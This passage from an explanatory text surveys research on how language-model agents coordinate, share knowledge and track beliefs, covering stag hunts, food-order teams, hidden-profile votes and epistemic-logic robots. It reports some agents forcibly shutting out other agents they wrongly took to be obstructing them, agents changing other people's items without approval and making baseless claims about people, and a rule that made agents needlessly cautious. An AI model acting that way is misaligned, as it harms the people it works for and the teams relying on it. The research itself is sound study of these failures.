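Showing agents a list in the same order can make them look better at coordinating than they are. When both of Yuan and colleagues' agents saw the targets in the same order, they completed 96.7% of the games that required them to choose the same target, even with ordinary instructions. With the same instructions but different orders, they completed less than 1%, although the rules warned them about this. Agents instructed to work out a division of labour still completed over 90% when the orders differed, often by sorting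 the targets by name. But alphabetical order is also a convention, and it puts *cat* before *dog* in English but *Hund* (dog) before *Katze* (cat) in German.

Two focal points can also compete. In another of Hayler and colleagues' games, one lever pays slightly more than the others, and a different lever has a big red arrow pointing to it. Gemini 3 Pro reliably wrote programs that choose the better-paid lever, while Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six of its programs. Either rule would have let the two models coordinate if both had followed it.

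When models find the same convention obvious, relying on it can score higher than playing safe. In a simple card game, the first player holds card 1 or 2 and can play A, B or C. If both players choose B, they are guaranteed a score of 8. They can score 10 if the first player uses A and C to signal the card and the second reads the signal correctly. Most of the programs the models wrote used A for 1 and C for 2, so pairs of programs by different models averaged 9.5.

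### Coordination-friendly definitions

Developers could avoid failures like those with the lamp by agreeing on conventions in advance, but they cannot foresee every lamp, lever and tunnel. Hayler and colleagues suggest that they agree on a more general text instead, which they call a coordination-friendly definition. Each developer adds it to the agent's instructions. Their handwritten version tells the agent to check two things before acting:

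- Does the plan use a signal that could just as well have the opposite meaning?
- Does the plan assign roles that the partners could just as well swap?

If the answer to either question is yes, the agent should look for another plan. In the game with the cat and the dog, this rules out the lamp, so Alice removes the wall. If Bob sees only a lamp, he stops.

In the later run with four models, every pairing now scored 5 in every game. Giving the models examples of good coordination from other games was less reliable, and some pairings still failed. The definition reduced the failure rate in six of the nine simple games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. It helped much less when models wrote programs in advance.

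Hayler and colleagues also had a model write and revise definitions automatically, keeping those that improved cross-play between programs. The best definition was a single sentence telling agents to prefer actions that make sense under several interpretations and to avoid those that work only if the partner guesses one unstated reason. With Grok 4.1 Fast, it worked better than the handwritten version.

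The definitions can make agents too cautious. One of the nine games is a ten-round variant of the lamp game, in which the players learn the right answer after each round. Alice can signal in the first round while Bob stops for 0.5. Bob then sees what her signal meant, and they can earn 10 in each of the other nine rounds, for a total of 90.5. With the handwritten definition, the agents never tried this and always took the safe total of 5.

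| Average score, each model paired with itself | Grok 4.1 Fast without the definition | Grok 4.1 Fast with it | GPT-5.2 without it | GPT-5.2 with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One round with the lamp | −0.75 | 5.00 | 4.50 | 5.00 |
| Ten rounds, total | 95.80 | 50.00 | 82.71 | 50.00 |

In the card game where models already agreed that A goes with 1, the average score for programs by different models fell from 9.5 to 7.1 with the definition, because it discouraged a convention that was arbitrary but worked. Hayler and colleagues accept the lower score because they consider excessive caution less harmful than a catastrophic misunderstanding. Their view is plausible when a safe alternative exists, as it does in both games.

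Yuan and colleagues tested the handwritten definition on their own tasks. It raised the share of completed games from 40.7% to 57.3% when the agents had to choose different targets, but lowered it from 96.7% to 66.7% when they had to choose the same one. With eight equally good targets, any choice relies on a convention that could have been different, so an agent that takes the definition literally has no acceptable move. But in a simulation of five agents harvesting from a shared resource, the definition more than doubled how long the resource lasted.

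The proposal also assumes that independent developers will adopt the same definition. Hayler and colleagues compare pairs in which both agents have the definition with pairs in which neither does, but the payoffs of the lamp game show what happens if only one agent follows it.

| Who follows the definition | What happens | Joint result |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Alice uses the lamp and Bob guesses | 10 if they read it alike, −10 if not |
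| Only Alice | Alice removes the wall and Bob names the animal he sees | 5 |
| Only Bob | Alice uses the lamp and Bob stops | 0.5 |
| Both | Alice removes the wall and Bob names the animal he sees | 5 |

This game is unusually forgiving because Alice can make her meaning clear without Bob's definition. In general, the definition works only if both partners hold it. If only Bob holds it, he stops even when he would have read the lamp as Alice intended.

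## Teams of agents with a shared channel

Agents that work as a team often have a group chat or forum that all of them can read. Posting a message there resembles the father's announcement to the muddy children, but it doesn't necessarily make the message common knowledge. Epistemic logic treats a public announcement as a single event, whereas an announcement on a shared channel takes several steps, any of which can fail.

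### From posting to common knowledge

Suppose agents 1, 2 and 3 look after the same database. Agent 1 finds that the latest backup is corrupt, which we again call p, and sends a message to tell the other two. A language model can use only what is in its context, the text it receives as input for its next step, so the message has to get into each agent's context and stay there.

| Step | How it might fail | Who knows p | Depth at which mutual knowledge fails |
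|---|---|---|---|
| Posted | Agent 1 writes the warning in its private notes but not in the chat | Agent 1 | 1 |
| Delivered | The chat software loses agent 3's copy | Agents 1 and 2 | 1 |
| Read | The message is waiting, but agent 3 is in the middle of a long task | Agents 1 and 2 | 1 |
| Understood | Agent 3 thinks "the backup" means the reserve database | Agents 1 and 2 | 1 |
| Still in context | Agent 3 read the message this morning, but its software has since shortened its context | Agents 1 and 2 | 1 |
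| Known by the others | Agent 3 knows about the backup, but agent 1 can't tell whether it does | All three | 2 |

The last step can also fail at a greater depth. Suppose all three agents have read and understood the message. If the chat doesn't show who has read what, agent 1 can't rule out that agent 3 missed it. Agent 1 then doesn't know that agent 3 knows p (K₁K₃p is false), so p is mutual knowledge but not to depth 2.

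Now suppose the chat keeps a log of who has read each message, and each agent checks it without the others noticing. Each agent then knows that all three know p, which is depth 2. But agent 1 can't rule out that agent 2 hasn't checked the log and so doesn't know whether agent 3 read the message. K₁K₂K₃p is therefore false, and the agents don't reach depth 3. Further private checks would add one level at a time, like the generals' confirmations. The agents would have common knowledge if the chat showed them all a notice that everyone had read the message, and each could count on everyone seeing it before their next step.

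Depth 1 fails if there is a gap, depth 2 fails if an agent can't rule out a gap, and depth 3 fails if an agent can't rule out that another agent is unsure whether there is a gap.

As with the generals' broadcasts, small failure rates add up in a large team. If each of four steps (delivery, reading, understanding and staying in context) independently succeeds 98% of the time, any one recipient can use a message 92% of the time, but nine recipients can all use it only 48% of the time.

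### Orders placed before reading the messages

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compares teams in which each user has their own agent with a single agent that serves all the users. In one set of tasks, the agents of 4, 8 or 16 people put together a shared food order with a spending limit, or book a trip and divide the cost. One person has a special request, such as only a side dish, or an early meal because of a medication schedule. The test is whether the final order or booking respects that request.

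A single agent respected the request 88% of the time with Claude Opus 5 and 75% with Claude Sonnet 5, compared with 44% and 37% for teams. The agents in each team used direct messages instead of a group chat, so the experiment mainly tests whether the one agent that places the order knows about the request.

Across four models, the agent that placed the order had been sent the request in 94% to 99% of the runs that ended with an order. But the software adds a new message to an agent's context only when the agent finishes its current turn, so an agent could place the order while the message was still waiting. The request was in the agent's context when it placed the order in only 47% to 67% of runs. The order respected the request 56% to 68% of the time when the request was in context, compared with 19% to 36% when it was not.

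These figures alone don't show that unread messages caused the failures, so Paliskara and colleagues took runs in which a team of Claude agents had failed and repeated them with various changes. The table shows how often the team respected the request in the new runs.

| Change | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 30.3% |
| Only a designated lead can place the order | 47.4% | 29.4% |
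| An agent can't place the order while it has unread messages | 73.1% | 62.3% |
| The same, with notes on each person's items and required acknowledgements | 78.9% | 72.0% |

The first row shows that many of the original failures were due to chance. Forced reading fixed another 28% of the runs with Opus 5 and 32% with Sonnet 5. After the researchers adjusted for whether the request was in the ordering agent's context, at most 10 percentage points of the gain remained for Opus 5 and at most 17 for Sonnet 5. This fits the explanation that the rule works mainly by getting the agent to read the message.

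In the last version, each person's agent had to acknowledge that person's items before anyone could place the order, and the acknowledgement lapsed if the items changed. The ordering agent then knew that the others had approved their items. This added only 6 to 10 points, and the uncertainty ranges overlap, so the evidence for a second level of knowledge is much weaker than for the first. The notes may also account for some of the difference.

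If all the agents knew about the forced reading, any agent that sent a request would know, without waiting for a receipt, that the ordering agent would see it in time. Similarly, a guaranteed deadline lets the muddy children draw conclusions from silence.

### Pooling what the agents know

A message can only go through these steps if an agent thinks to post it. Anthropic tested this with hidden-profile tasks, in which groups of four agents discuss a decision, such as whom to hire or which property to buy, and then vote for one of two options. The facts that all four share favour the wrong option, but each agent also has facts the others lack, and together these show that the other option is better.

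Suppose all four agents know three strengths of candidate A, and each knows one strength of candidate B that the others don't. If all strengths count equally, each agent sees A ahead by three to one, but B is ahead by four to three once they pool their facts. The group has distributed knowledge that B is better, though every member has reason to prefer A.

Groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents chose the better option in about 85% of 400 runs, compared with 17% to 36% for groups of the other models Anthropic tested. Four agents voting by coin toss would give the better option at least three votes 31% of the time, so discussion among the other models helped little or even did harm. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly 100% of the time, so the models could weigh the evidence once they had it.

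Anthropic compares this with studies of people, in which discussions focus on what everyone already knows. Facts that only one person has either never come up or get dropped once a consensus forms. The scores don't show which happened more often among the agents. An agent has to realise that the others may not have a fact to see that it is worth mentioning, so an agent that takes everything in its own instructions to be common knowledge has no reason to share what the others lack.

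Paliskara and colleagues looked more closely at where the facts ended up. In their simulated clinic, urgent patients need an appointment by a deadline, but the calendar is full, so an agent has to move another patient's routine visit. Each caller has a separate agent, and the 17 to 52 agents can message one another and write notes that all of them can see. In the harder version, the facts that make a case urgent arrive over two to five calls.

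Teams of Opus 5 agents solved 70% of these cases, and a single Opus 5 agent solved 85%. For 80% of the patients the teams failed, at least one agent had all the facts by the end. The agent handling the case had them at its last action 57% of the time. With Sonnet 5, at least one agent had all the facts at some point for only 47% of the patients the teams failed. So Sonnet 5's teams often had only distributed knowledge that a patient was urgent, while Opus 5's teams more often failed to use information that one agent had in full.

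Across both versions, Opus 5 teams did better without direct messages than with them, 81% to 70% on the runs that allow a comparison. The teams without direct messages still had the shared notes and the calendar, which may have given them most of what they needed.

Instructions helped much more. The most effective set told every agent not to offer urgent patients any alternative to a same-day visit, to act on information that came from another caller, and to book before ending the call. With these rules, the teams' success rate across both versions rose from 71% to 95% for Opus 5 and from 65% to 92% for Sonnet 5. Both rates are higher than the single agents' 84% and 74%, though the single agents didn't have the same instructions. The rules contain no facts about any patient, so much of the improvement must come from using information that the agents already had or could easily find.

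### Confirming something false

Two agents can also tell each other everything they know and still hold false beliefs about their shared task. In *PARLEY*, Hernandez and Wilson (2026) had pairs of agents solve four kinds of puzzle by talking, 100 times each. Both agents ran GPT-4o, a 2024 model.

In one puzzle, the first agent sees four abstract shapes in a row and describes them to the second, which has to arrange matching shapes without seeing the originals. Every message arrives, so success depends largely on how well the agents describe and understand the shapes. They solved this puzzle 34% of the time. In another, both agents see the same grid, but one can place only crosses and the other only circles. They solved that one 73% of the time. The overall success rate was 60.5%.

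Hernandez and Wilson then had GPT-4o list the errors in every conversation, and sorted the 1,621 results into groups.

| Kind of error | Share of all errors |
|---|---|
| Verification: declaring success too early or losing track of the shared state | 34.7% |
| Grounding: vague or ambiguous messages | 17.4% |
| Failing to use feedback | 21.2% |
| Forgetting what they had already tried | 15.1% |
| Misreading images or spatial layouts | 11.6% |

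In one grid puzzle, a checking tool showed that one square was still wrong, but both agents blamed the tool and declared that the grids matched. Each could see from the chat what the other believed, so they had something close to a common belief, but it was false. A test that counts only agreement and acknowledgements could easily misclassify this as common knowledge.

How often a type of error occurred doesn't show how much damage it did. Verification errors occurred in 89% of successful conversations and 70% of unsuccessful ones, perhaps because pairs that checked more often had more chances to make a mistake and correct it. Verification errors did predict failure once the researchers controlled for the puzzle and the other errors. Failing to use feedback was a clearer warning sign, occurring in 79% of unsuccessful conversations but only 22% of successful ones. GPT-4o also judged its own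 conversations, so the categories may reflect its blind spots.

In another 200 conversations, the agents had extra instructions for avoiding these errors, such as "confirm a shared understanding before proceeding" and "trust the tools over your own intuition". The success rate rose to 70.5%. The agents received all the instructions together, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from confirming a shared understanding.

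### Agents that don't know about one another

All these teams at least knew that they were teams. In another of Anthropic's experiments, three copies of a model each had to translate the same program into a different programming language, without knowing at first that the others existed. Each agent found that its work kept disappearing. The cause could have been a technical fault, a hostile intruder or a colleague with conflicting instructions, and each calls for a different response.

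The agents quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times with each model, for up to four hours. Some runs ended when one agent shut out the others by force, some when all but one gave up, and others when the agents agreed on a truce. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, sometimes after one agent had won by force and then reversed what it had done. Most runs with the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never reached a settlement.

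In many of the truces, the agents realized that their instructions conflicted, explained this in shared files and asked a person to decide. A short message from each agent about its task could have prevented the misunderstanding, but the conflict would have remained because the program could end up in only one language. The difference between models therefore reflects both how well they understand one another's reasons and how willing they are to stop.

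Missing knowledge about other agents explains only some of the failures in such systems. *ToMAS* (Ishfaq and Melo, 2026) examined 242 records of agent teams that another research project had labelled as showing misalignment between agents. Only 39 records (16%) clearly showed both an agent failing to take account of what another knew, believed or intended, and what that agent should have done instead. In one, the agent in charge of a Spotify account needed an access token, but its supervisor acted as though a password would do.

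The criteria were strict, so some of the other records may also involve missing knowledge. And 217 of the 242 came from a single system for writing software, so the share could be quite different in other systems.

### When messages may be false

Messages between agents can fail to have their intended effect, and they can also be false, unlike public announcements in epistemic logic, which are true by definition. If agent 3 posts that the backup is fine and everyone sees the post, it can become common knowledge that agent 3 said so. Whether the others can conclude that the backup is fine depends on how far they can trust agent 3.

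An agent can send false messages without intending to deceive anyone, and forcing the other agents to read something it made up won't help. In the food orders and bookings, 58% of Opus 5 team runs and 53% of Sonnet 5 team runs contained at least one claim about a person that the agent had no basis for. Opus 5 was also the judge, and Paliskara and colleagues did not check its judgements against human ones or establish that the claims caused any failures.

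Anthropic tested whether models can identify an unreliable source. An agent made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which of two routes to take, based only on reports from four scouts. The scouts were simple scripts, and one gave false reports at a fixed rate. The agent got no warning that any scout might be unreliable, but the scouts' reports partly overlapped, so the false ones eventually conflicted with others.

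If two scouts disagree about a road, at least one is wrong, but the agent can't tell which. If a third scout has seen the same road and agrees with one of them, the other is probably the liar. Anthropic compared the models with a rule that averages all reports and a rule that ignores a scout once two others have contradicted it. Mythos 5 chose the right route about 85% of the time even when the scout lied often, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%.

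Comparing sources would not have been enough in the hidden-profile task, where the decisive facts have only one source. An agent that dismissed every claim lacking a second source would catch more lies but miss those facts. Anthropic concludes that making models generally more trusting or more suspicious would fix one problem and worsen the other.

Sometimes agents must decide whether to rely on what others say they will do. *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026) examines this decision using a game called the stag hunt, in which four players each choose to hunt a stag or a hare. If all four hunt the stag, each gets 10 points. Otherwise, those who hunt the stag get nothing. A player who hunts a hare always gets 3 points. Before choosing, each player broadcasts one word, which is not binding. Each game has five rounds, and everyone can see what happened in earlier rounds.

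In the main version, the players were four different models from 2024: Mixtral 8x22B, Qwen2.5 72B, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3. All four hunted the stag in 77% of rounds. The researchers then replaced one player with a script that always says "stag" and always hunts a hare, so the hunt could no longer succeed. The other three players chose the stag 98% of the time in the first round, 43% in the second, and between 27% and 43% in later rounds.

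A player should hunt the stag only if it thinks there is more than a 30% chance that all the others will. After a few broken promises, the chance is close to zero. Mixtral and DeepSeek usually switched to hares for good, but Qwen and Llama usually didn't, and earned far less. In one final round, Qwen noted that the same player had always hunted a hare, but wrongly took the friendly words as a possible sign of growing trust.

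El Mir and colleagues also hid some messages in games where nobody was programmed to lie. In a ring, each player sees only its two neighbours' words. In a star, one central player sees everyone's words and the others see only the central player's word. The table shows how often all four hunted the stag.

| | All words visible | Ring | Star |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt says what each player can see | 70% | 5% | 0% |
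| The prompt doesn't mention it | 100% | 100% | 80% |

El Mir and colleagues conclude that cooperation collapsed because the players knew some words were hidden, and that the hidden words themselves did little harm. In a possible-worlds model, a player in the ring who is told about the limits has to allow for worlds in which the fourth player said "hare". A player who isn't told may falsely believe it has heard everybody, but this does no harm as long as everyone else means to cooperate.

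The prompts also differed in other ways. The version that described the limits also asked whether it was safe to cooperate, and the other version left out the number of players. Success differed by 30 points between the two versions even when every word was visible, so some of the effect must come from the wording. The comparison within the first row is more convincing, because success fell from 70% to 5% or less when the prompt said that some words were hidden. It still doesn't fully isolate the effect, since a question about safety may matter more when there are unseen players.

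In *Be Careful Who You Trust*, Liu, Dalton and colleagues (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2, in a more forgiving version of the stag hunt, where only some of the players have to hunt the stag for the hunt to succeed. The players take turns announcing their choices, each with a short explanation. For some players, a program reverses the choice before anyone else sees it and has the same model write a new explanation to match. Nobody is told that this can happen.

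In the main setting there were five players, and at least three had to choose the stag for the hunt to succeed. When the program reversed one player's choices, the hunt succeeded 97% of the time. When it reversed four players' choices, the rate fell to 12%, although the players' original choices would have succeeded 78% of the time. Most of this drop comes from the reversals themselves. If all five players choose the stag and the program reverses three of those choices, only two hunters are left, however well the players reason.

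The players were more likely to choose the stag when more of the visible announcements said "stag". With three or four reversed players, the altered record also predicted the unaltered players' choices better than the hidden original choices did. This doesn't show that the players were gullible, because the program reversed actions as well as announcements. The altered record therefore matched the actions that determined the result, even though some players had originally chosen differently. Liu and colleagues point out that a test of misleading messages alone would have to alter the announcements but not the actions. They also had no matching five-player games without reversals.

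### Supplying knowledge or needing less of it

A team can avoid some of these failures by getting missing information to the agents that need it, as forced reading does. It can also organise the work so that fewer agents need the information. At the extreme, one agent serves everyone, so all the requests are in a single context from the start and no agent has to post or read anything on the channel.

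In one of Paliskara and colleagues' environments, 4 to 16 agents, each working for a different researcher, share a computing budget that is too small for all the researchers' jobs. Teams of Opus 5 agents achieved 30% of the best possible value, while a single Opus 5 agent achieved 64%. For Sonnet 5, the figures were 12% and 32%. Many agents did nothing, and the share of Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66% to 10% as teams grew from 4 agents to 16.

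The researchers then added a lead with no jobs of its own and told it to rank the others' jobs by value. With this lead, teams of four and eight did better than a single agent, but the largest teams did not. When only the lead could start or stop jobs, the other agents didn't need to know one another's plans. A lead that could only give advice also helped, but the others had to read and follow its advice.

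Appointing a lead made almost no difference to the food orders. The lead was simply the only agent allowed to place the order, and it could still do so before reading the request. Having a lead reduces the number of agents that need to know something, but the lead still has to know it. The title alone doesn't do much either. When Anthropic had large groups of agents build a computer game together, making one of them the chief executive hardly changed the results.

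Stated rules and priorities give every agent the same information in advance, but they work only if the agents act on them. For the food orders, Paliskara and colleagues also put house rules in each agent's instructions, including one against changing another person's items without approval from that person's agent. The share of orders and bookings that respected the special request rose from 44% to 58% for Opus 5 and from 37% to 61% for Sonnet 5. Yet more than 90% of the harmful changes agents made to someone else's items still came before any message from that person's agent.

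Priorities worked better when four agents each needed a software fix approved before a deadline and there wasn't time for all four. Without guidance, teams achieved 81% of the best possible value with Opus 5 and 78% with Sonnet 5, compared with 92% and 93% for a single agent. The teams often processed less important fixes first. When everyone had the release manager's priority list and a lead began by dropping the last fix on it, teams of both models reached 97%. Without a lead, Opus 5 teams did about as well with the list alone, and Sonnet 5 teams did if they were also told to drop the last fix.

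The list ranks the fixes by importance and determines who gives way, so the agents don't have to negotiate. The agent at the bottom can withdraw without knowing whether anyone else has read the list, but the agent at the top still depends on the others to let it go first.

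## Systems that compute what each agent knows

Agents in teams often failed because they didn't work out what another agent had or hadn't seen. A program can do this for them. In the tests with nested beliefs, models did better when they only recorded who saw what and a program worked out the answer. Several research systems go further by storing all or part of a possible-worlds model and updating it after every event.

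### A robot that tracks false beliefs

*Implementing Theory of Mind on a Robot Using Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (Dissing and Bolander, 2020) describes a humanoid robot that watches people move coloured cubes between closed boxes and walk in and out of the room. The robot uses dynamic epistemic logic, which is epistemic logic with rules for how events change the model. Each world in the robot's model specifies which box each cube is in and which people can see one another.

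When somebody acts, the program makes two copies of the model. It leaves one unchanged and carries out the action in the other, which contains the actual world. In the changed copy, people who saw the action consider only worlds in that copy possible, while people who missed it consider only worlds in the unchanged copy possible.

Suppose Sally puts the red cube in box 1 and leaves, and Anne then moves it to box 2. The model now has an actual world, where the cube is in box 2, and a second world, where it is still in box 1. Sally considers only the second world possible. To answer "Where does Sally believe the red cube is?", the robot looks up the cube's location in that world. To answer where Anne believes Sally believes it is, the robot goes from the actual world to the one Anne considers possible, then from there to the one Sally considers possible, and looks up the cube's location there.

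Fifty people who were unfamiliar with the robot acted out scenes like this. The robot correctly identified the false belief in all 25 runs. In most runs, though, someone had to repeat an action that the robot had missed, usually because a cube moved too fast for the cameras.

Dissing and Bolander then devised a scene with three people. A and B each move the cube to box 2 while the other is out of the room, and C moves it back to box 1 in between. A and B both end up correctly believing that the cube is in box 2, but each wrongly thinks the other believes it is in box 1. The robot answered correctly, although nobody had programmed it for this scene. If each of the scene's ten actions doubled the number of worlds, a single world would become 1,024, but the robot drops worlds that can't be reached by any chain of steps from the actual world, and only four remain.

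The model also stays small because the robot assumes that it knows where everything is. It starts with one world, and others appear only when people miss something. The robot therefore can't allow for its own mistakes. It also can't model how people recover from theirs. If Sally hears that the cube is in box 2, a public announcement removes the only world she considered possible and leaves her with none. This is awkward because the robot is meant to correct such mistakes. When someone says she has come for a cube, the robot speaks up only if its model shows that she is wrong about where it is. Dissing and Bolander suggest ranking worlds by plausibility instead, as Bozdag and Roy do for the sailboat.

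The program also simplifies by treating all the people it tracks as seeing one another. The logic can represent someone secretly watching through a window, but this robot's software would not record that.

Bolander, Dissing and Herrmann's *DEL-based Epistemic Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) has a robot plan its actions by taking other agents' perspectives, so that it can coordinate with people without first agreeing on a plan. An epistemic planner searches for actions that lead to a goal, which can be a state of knowledge. Bolander's tutorial *Epistemic Planning* (2020) uses the two generals as an example. A plan with n messages can give them mutual knowledge of depth n that they will attack at dawn, but no plan can give them common knowledge of it.

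Some later robots keep much simpler records. The one in *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* (2026) compares its estimate of where things are with its estimate of where a person believes them to be. If an object is too far from where the person thinks it is, a language model decides whether it matters for what she is doing, and the robot tells her if it does. This covers false beliefs about objects, but not beliefs about beliefs.

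Robots that can't communicate have more need to reason about one another. In *Higher Order Reasoning for Collaborative Communicationless Mobile Robot Operations* (2026), robots search an area for tasks. Each robot keeps a list with one entry per robot. It sets an entry to 1 if it believes that robot has found a given task, and to 0 otherwise. It also predicts what the other robots will do. *Implicit Coordination using Active Epistemic Inference for Multi-Robot Systems* (2025) combines similar reasoning with probabilities.

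### Twenty facts, a million worlds

Each additional yes-or-no fact doubles the number of possible worlds, so n facts make 2ⁿ worlds. Twenty facts make 1,048,576 worlds, and 30 make more than a billion. A program that lists all the worlds must also record which worlds each agent can't tell apart.

Symbolic methods store a description of the worlds instead of listing them. Suppose there are 20 children and the father announces that at least one is muddy. This leaves 1,048,575 worlds, but a program can test whether a given world is among them by checking the children one at a time until it finds a muddy one, which takes at most 20 checks. A binary decision diagram stores these checks and merges branches that continue in the same way.

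After nine requests at which nobody moves, at least ten children must be muddy. That leaves 616,666 possible worlds, but the diagram represents them with only 110 yes-or-no questions, because the program only has to track how many children are left to check and how many muddy ones it has counted.

A diagram can also leave out facts that make no difference. Anne can't see her own forehead, so what she knows can't depend on it, and a diagram of what she knows doesn't need to include it. *Exploiting Asymmetry in Logic Puzzles* (2023) examines a variant of these diagrams that leaves out facts that must be false, which can save space when few facts are true.

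These savings depend on regularities that not every situation has. *Comparing State-Representations for DEL Model Checking* (Behnke, Gattinger and colleagues, 2025) proved that checking a statement about knowledge in a model stored this way is PSPACE-complete, even if nothing changes. No known method solves PSPACE-complete problems in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the input.

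Planners must also consider many possible sequences of actions. According to *A Study of Belief Revision Postulates in Multi-Agent Systems (Extended Version)* (2026), planners use a single model for all the agents' beliefs so that they have only one model to update after each action. *Scaling Multi-Agent Epistemic Planning through GNN-Derived Heuristics* (2025) uses neural networks to guide the search.

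### Joint decisions without messages

If two agents can each work out what is common knowledge between them, they can base joint decisions on that alone, without the whole model. In *Multi-Agent Common Knowledge Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Schroeder de Witt, Foerster and colleagues trained agents to do this in battles from the video game StarCraft II.

Each agent controls one unit, which sees everything within a fixed radius. Suppose units A and B see each other, A also sees enemies 1, 2 and 3, and B also sees enemies 2, 3 and 4. A knows where B is and how far B can see, so A can tell that B sees enemies 2 and 3 but not 1. B can likewise tell that A sees 2 and 3 but not 4, so both arrive at the same set, enemies 2 and 3.

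Schroeder de Witt and colleagues prove that if all members of a group can see one another, whatever they all see is common knowledge among them. If even one member can't see another, the group has no common knowledge of this kind. So a third unit that can see A and B but is outside their range of sight shares none with them.

Suppose that A and B have learned the same rule, which takes the shared set of enemies and returns a pair of actions, such as "A attacks enemy 2 and B attacks enemy 3". Each applies the rule to the same set, gets the same pair and carries out its own action. Neither needs to tell the other what it decided, because the other has already calculated it. But if A also let enemy 1 affect its choice, B could not repeat the calculation and might expect a different action from A.

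The agents can rely on conventions because they learned the rule together. They also know which of them is A and which is B, so they can take different roles. The rule can involve chance, as long as both use the same random numbers.

However, joint decisions ignore everything that only one agent sees. The system therefore lets each pair choose between a joint action and separate actions, which each agent selects using all its own information. In the battle where the researchers examined this choice, pairs learned to act separately in most situations where few enemies were visible to both agents.

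On all three StarCraft maps, the agents learned faster and ended up winning more often than agents trained by a similar method that didn't use common knowledge. They also learned faster than QMIX, the leading method at the time, though the final results were similar. Choosing which agents to pair takes a lot of computation in large teams, since 11 agents can split into pairs, with one left over, in 10,395 ways. Limiting the choice to a random selection of these pairings made the agents only modestly worse.

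The proof assumes that the agents see everything within their radius perfectly. If they can misjudge what they see, they may not have common knowledge, for much the same reason as with the sailboat. Shared random numbers can then make them less likely to act differently. Suppose A's view leads it to attack with probability 0.6, and B's view leads it to attack with probability 0.7. If they choose independently, they act differently 46% of the time. If both use the same random number between 0 and 1, and each attacks when the number is below its own probability, they act differently only when the number falls between 0.6 and 0.7, which is 10% of the time.

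A related method from control theory divides each agent's information into a common part and a private part. An imaginary coordinator sees only the common part and gives each agent a rule for using the private part, such as "start the repair unless your own queue is full". The agents don't need a real coordinator, because each can calculate which rules the coordinator would choose. This turns a problem with several decision-makers into a problem with one, but the new problem can be very large. If two agents each have two possible actions and ten possible private observations, there are 2¹⁰ rules for each agent and over a million pairs of rules.

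In *Principled Learning-to-Communicate with Quasi-Classical Information Structures*, Liu, You and Zhang (2026) extend this method to agents that also learn what to tell one another when communication carries a penalty. They show that the problem is intractable in general, and concentrate on cases where, roughly, an agent affected by another's action also knows what the other knew when it acted. For several such cases, they give algorithms whose running time grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. In their model, anything an agent shares becomes common information among all the agents, which excludes unread messages like those that spoiled the food orders.

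### A record of a conversation

Agents that work through text have to keep track of claims rather than the exact positions of units in a game. A language model may rely on a claim that the other agents gave up long ago. He et al. built their program to detect such cases and calibrated it on the muddy children puzzle.

A language model called the interpreter first translates each message into one or more of eight operations, such as reporting an observation, proposing a hypothesis or revising a claim. Ordinary software then updates a record with four parts:

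- a possible-worlds model in which some worlds are more plausible than others
- a list of claims, with their current status and any claims that count against them
- what each speaker has publicly committed to
- which other claims each claim rests on

He and colleagues wrote a conversation in which three engineers investigate an outage. Users can't log in, and a data store that several services share is overloaded. The table tracks the claim that the overloaded store is causing the login failures.

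| Message | Operation | Status of the claim | Worlds in which it is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carol suggests it | Hypothesise | Active | Become more plausible |
| Alice notices that the error messages don't fit | Undermine | Weakened | Become less plausible |
| Alice rejects it | Revise | Abandoned | Removed |
| Carol suggests that the login failures are overloading the store | Hypothesise and revise | Still abandoned | Still removed |

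To check a new message, the program starts with the message's claim and follows the links to every claim it depends on. If any of these claims no longer stands, the message fails the check. When someone withdraws a claim, the program can also follow the links backwards to find every conclusion affected.

The time a check takes grows only in proportion to the number of claims and links. The engineers' conversation has 15 propositions, and so up to 32,768 possible worlds, but the check doesn't need to examine them. In a conversation of 2,000 turns, finding the conclusions affected by a withdrawal took less than half a microsecond, compared with 190 microseconds for replaying the history. In another set of 64 test cases, GPT-4o also found the right conclusions every time when given only the relevant steps, and in 61 cases when given everything. The program's main advantages on this task are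 therefore speed and predictability.

The record also helps models answer questions. In one benchmark, a model reads a long list of facts, more than a third of which later change, and has to answer with the current ones. He and his colleagues compared their record with a standard retrieval system that looks up the 50 most relevant facts. These are the percentages of correct answers.

| Model | One fact needed, retrieval | One fact needed, record | Several linked facts, retrieval | Several linked facts, record |
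|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46% | 98% | 4% | 64% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 98% | 13% | 74% |

With the record, the model had to read at most 174 tokens (short pieces of text) per question, compared with up to 114,500 when it read the full list. But the software received the changes in a structured form. If the interpreter has to extract them from the text, it uses about 495,000 tokens to process a 32,000-token list, so the record saves tokens overall only after about 15 questions.

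On long conversations about ordinary topics, the record helped only when somebody had revised a relevant claim. In those cases, it scored 0.25 on average, compared with 0.20 for retrieval. When nobody had revised a relevant claim, both scored about 0.35.

A message that passes the check may still be false, because a false report remains active if nobody challenges it. The software also treats every observation as a public announcement, assuming that the speaker is sincere and everyone hears it. When an engineer reports an error, the error immediately becomes common knowledge in the model, but a post on a real shared channel may never become common knowledge.

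### Tracking common ground around a table

*Distributed Partial Information Puzzles* (Zhu, Bradford and colleagues, 2026) compares fixed rules with language models at tracking what a group agrees on. In the puzzle, three people each see one side of a Lego structure and have to tell a fourth person how to build it. The researchers recorded 33 groups and had annotators write down the speech, actions and gestures of ten of them.

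The rules assume that people believe what they see, what they say and what their actions imply. If at least two people accept that the green block is on the red one, the tracker adds this claim to their common ground. If one of them doubts it, the tracker removes that person from the list of people who accept it, and if someone rejects it, the tracker deletes the claim. This tests for mutual belief rather than common belief, though the difference may seldom matter when four people are sitting around a table.

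Zhu and colleagues compared each tracker's predictions with the blocks actually in place. A score of 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no overlap. These scores are averages for nine groups.

| Tracker | After each turn | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | 0.06 | 0.37 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.12 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.14 | 0.67 |
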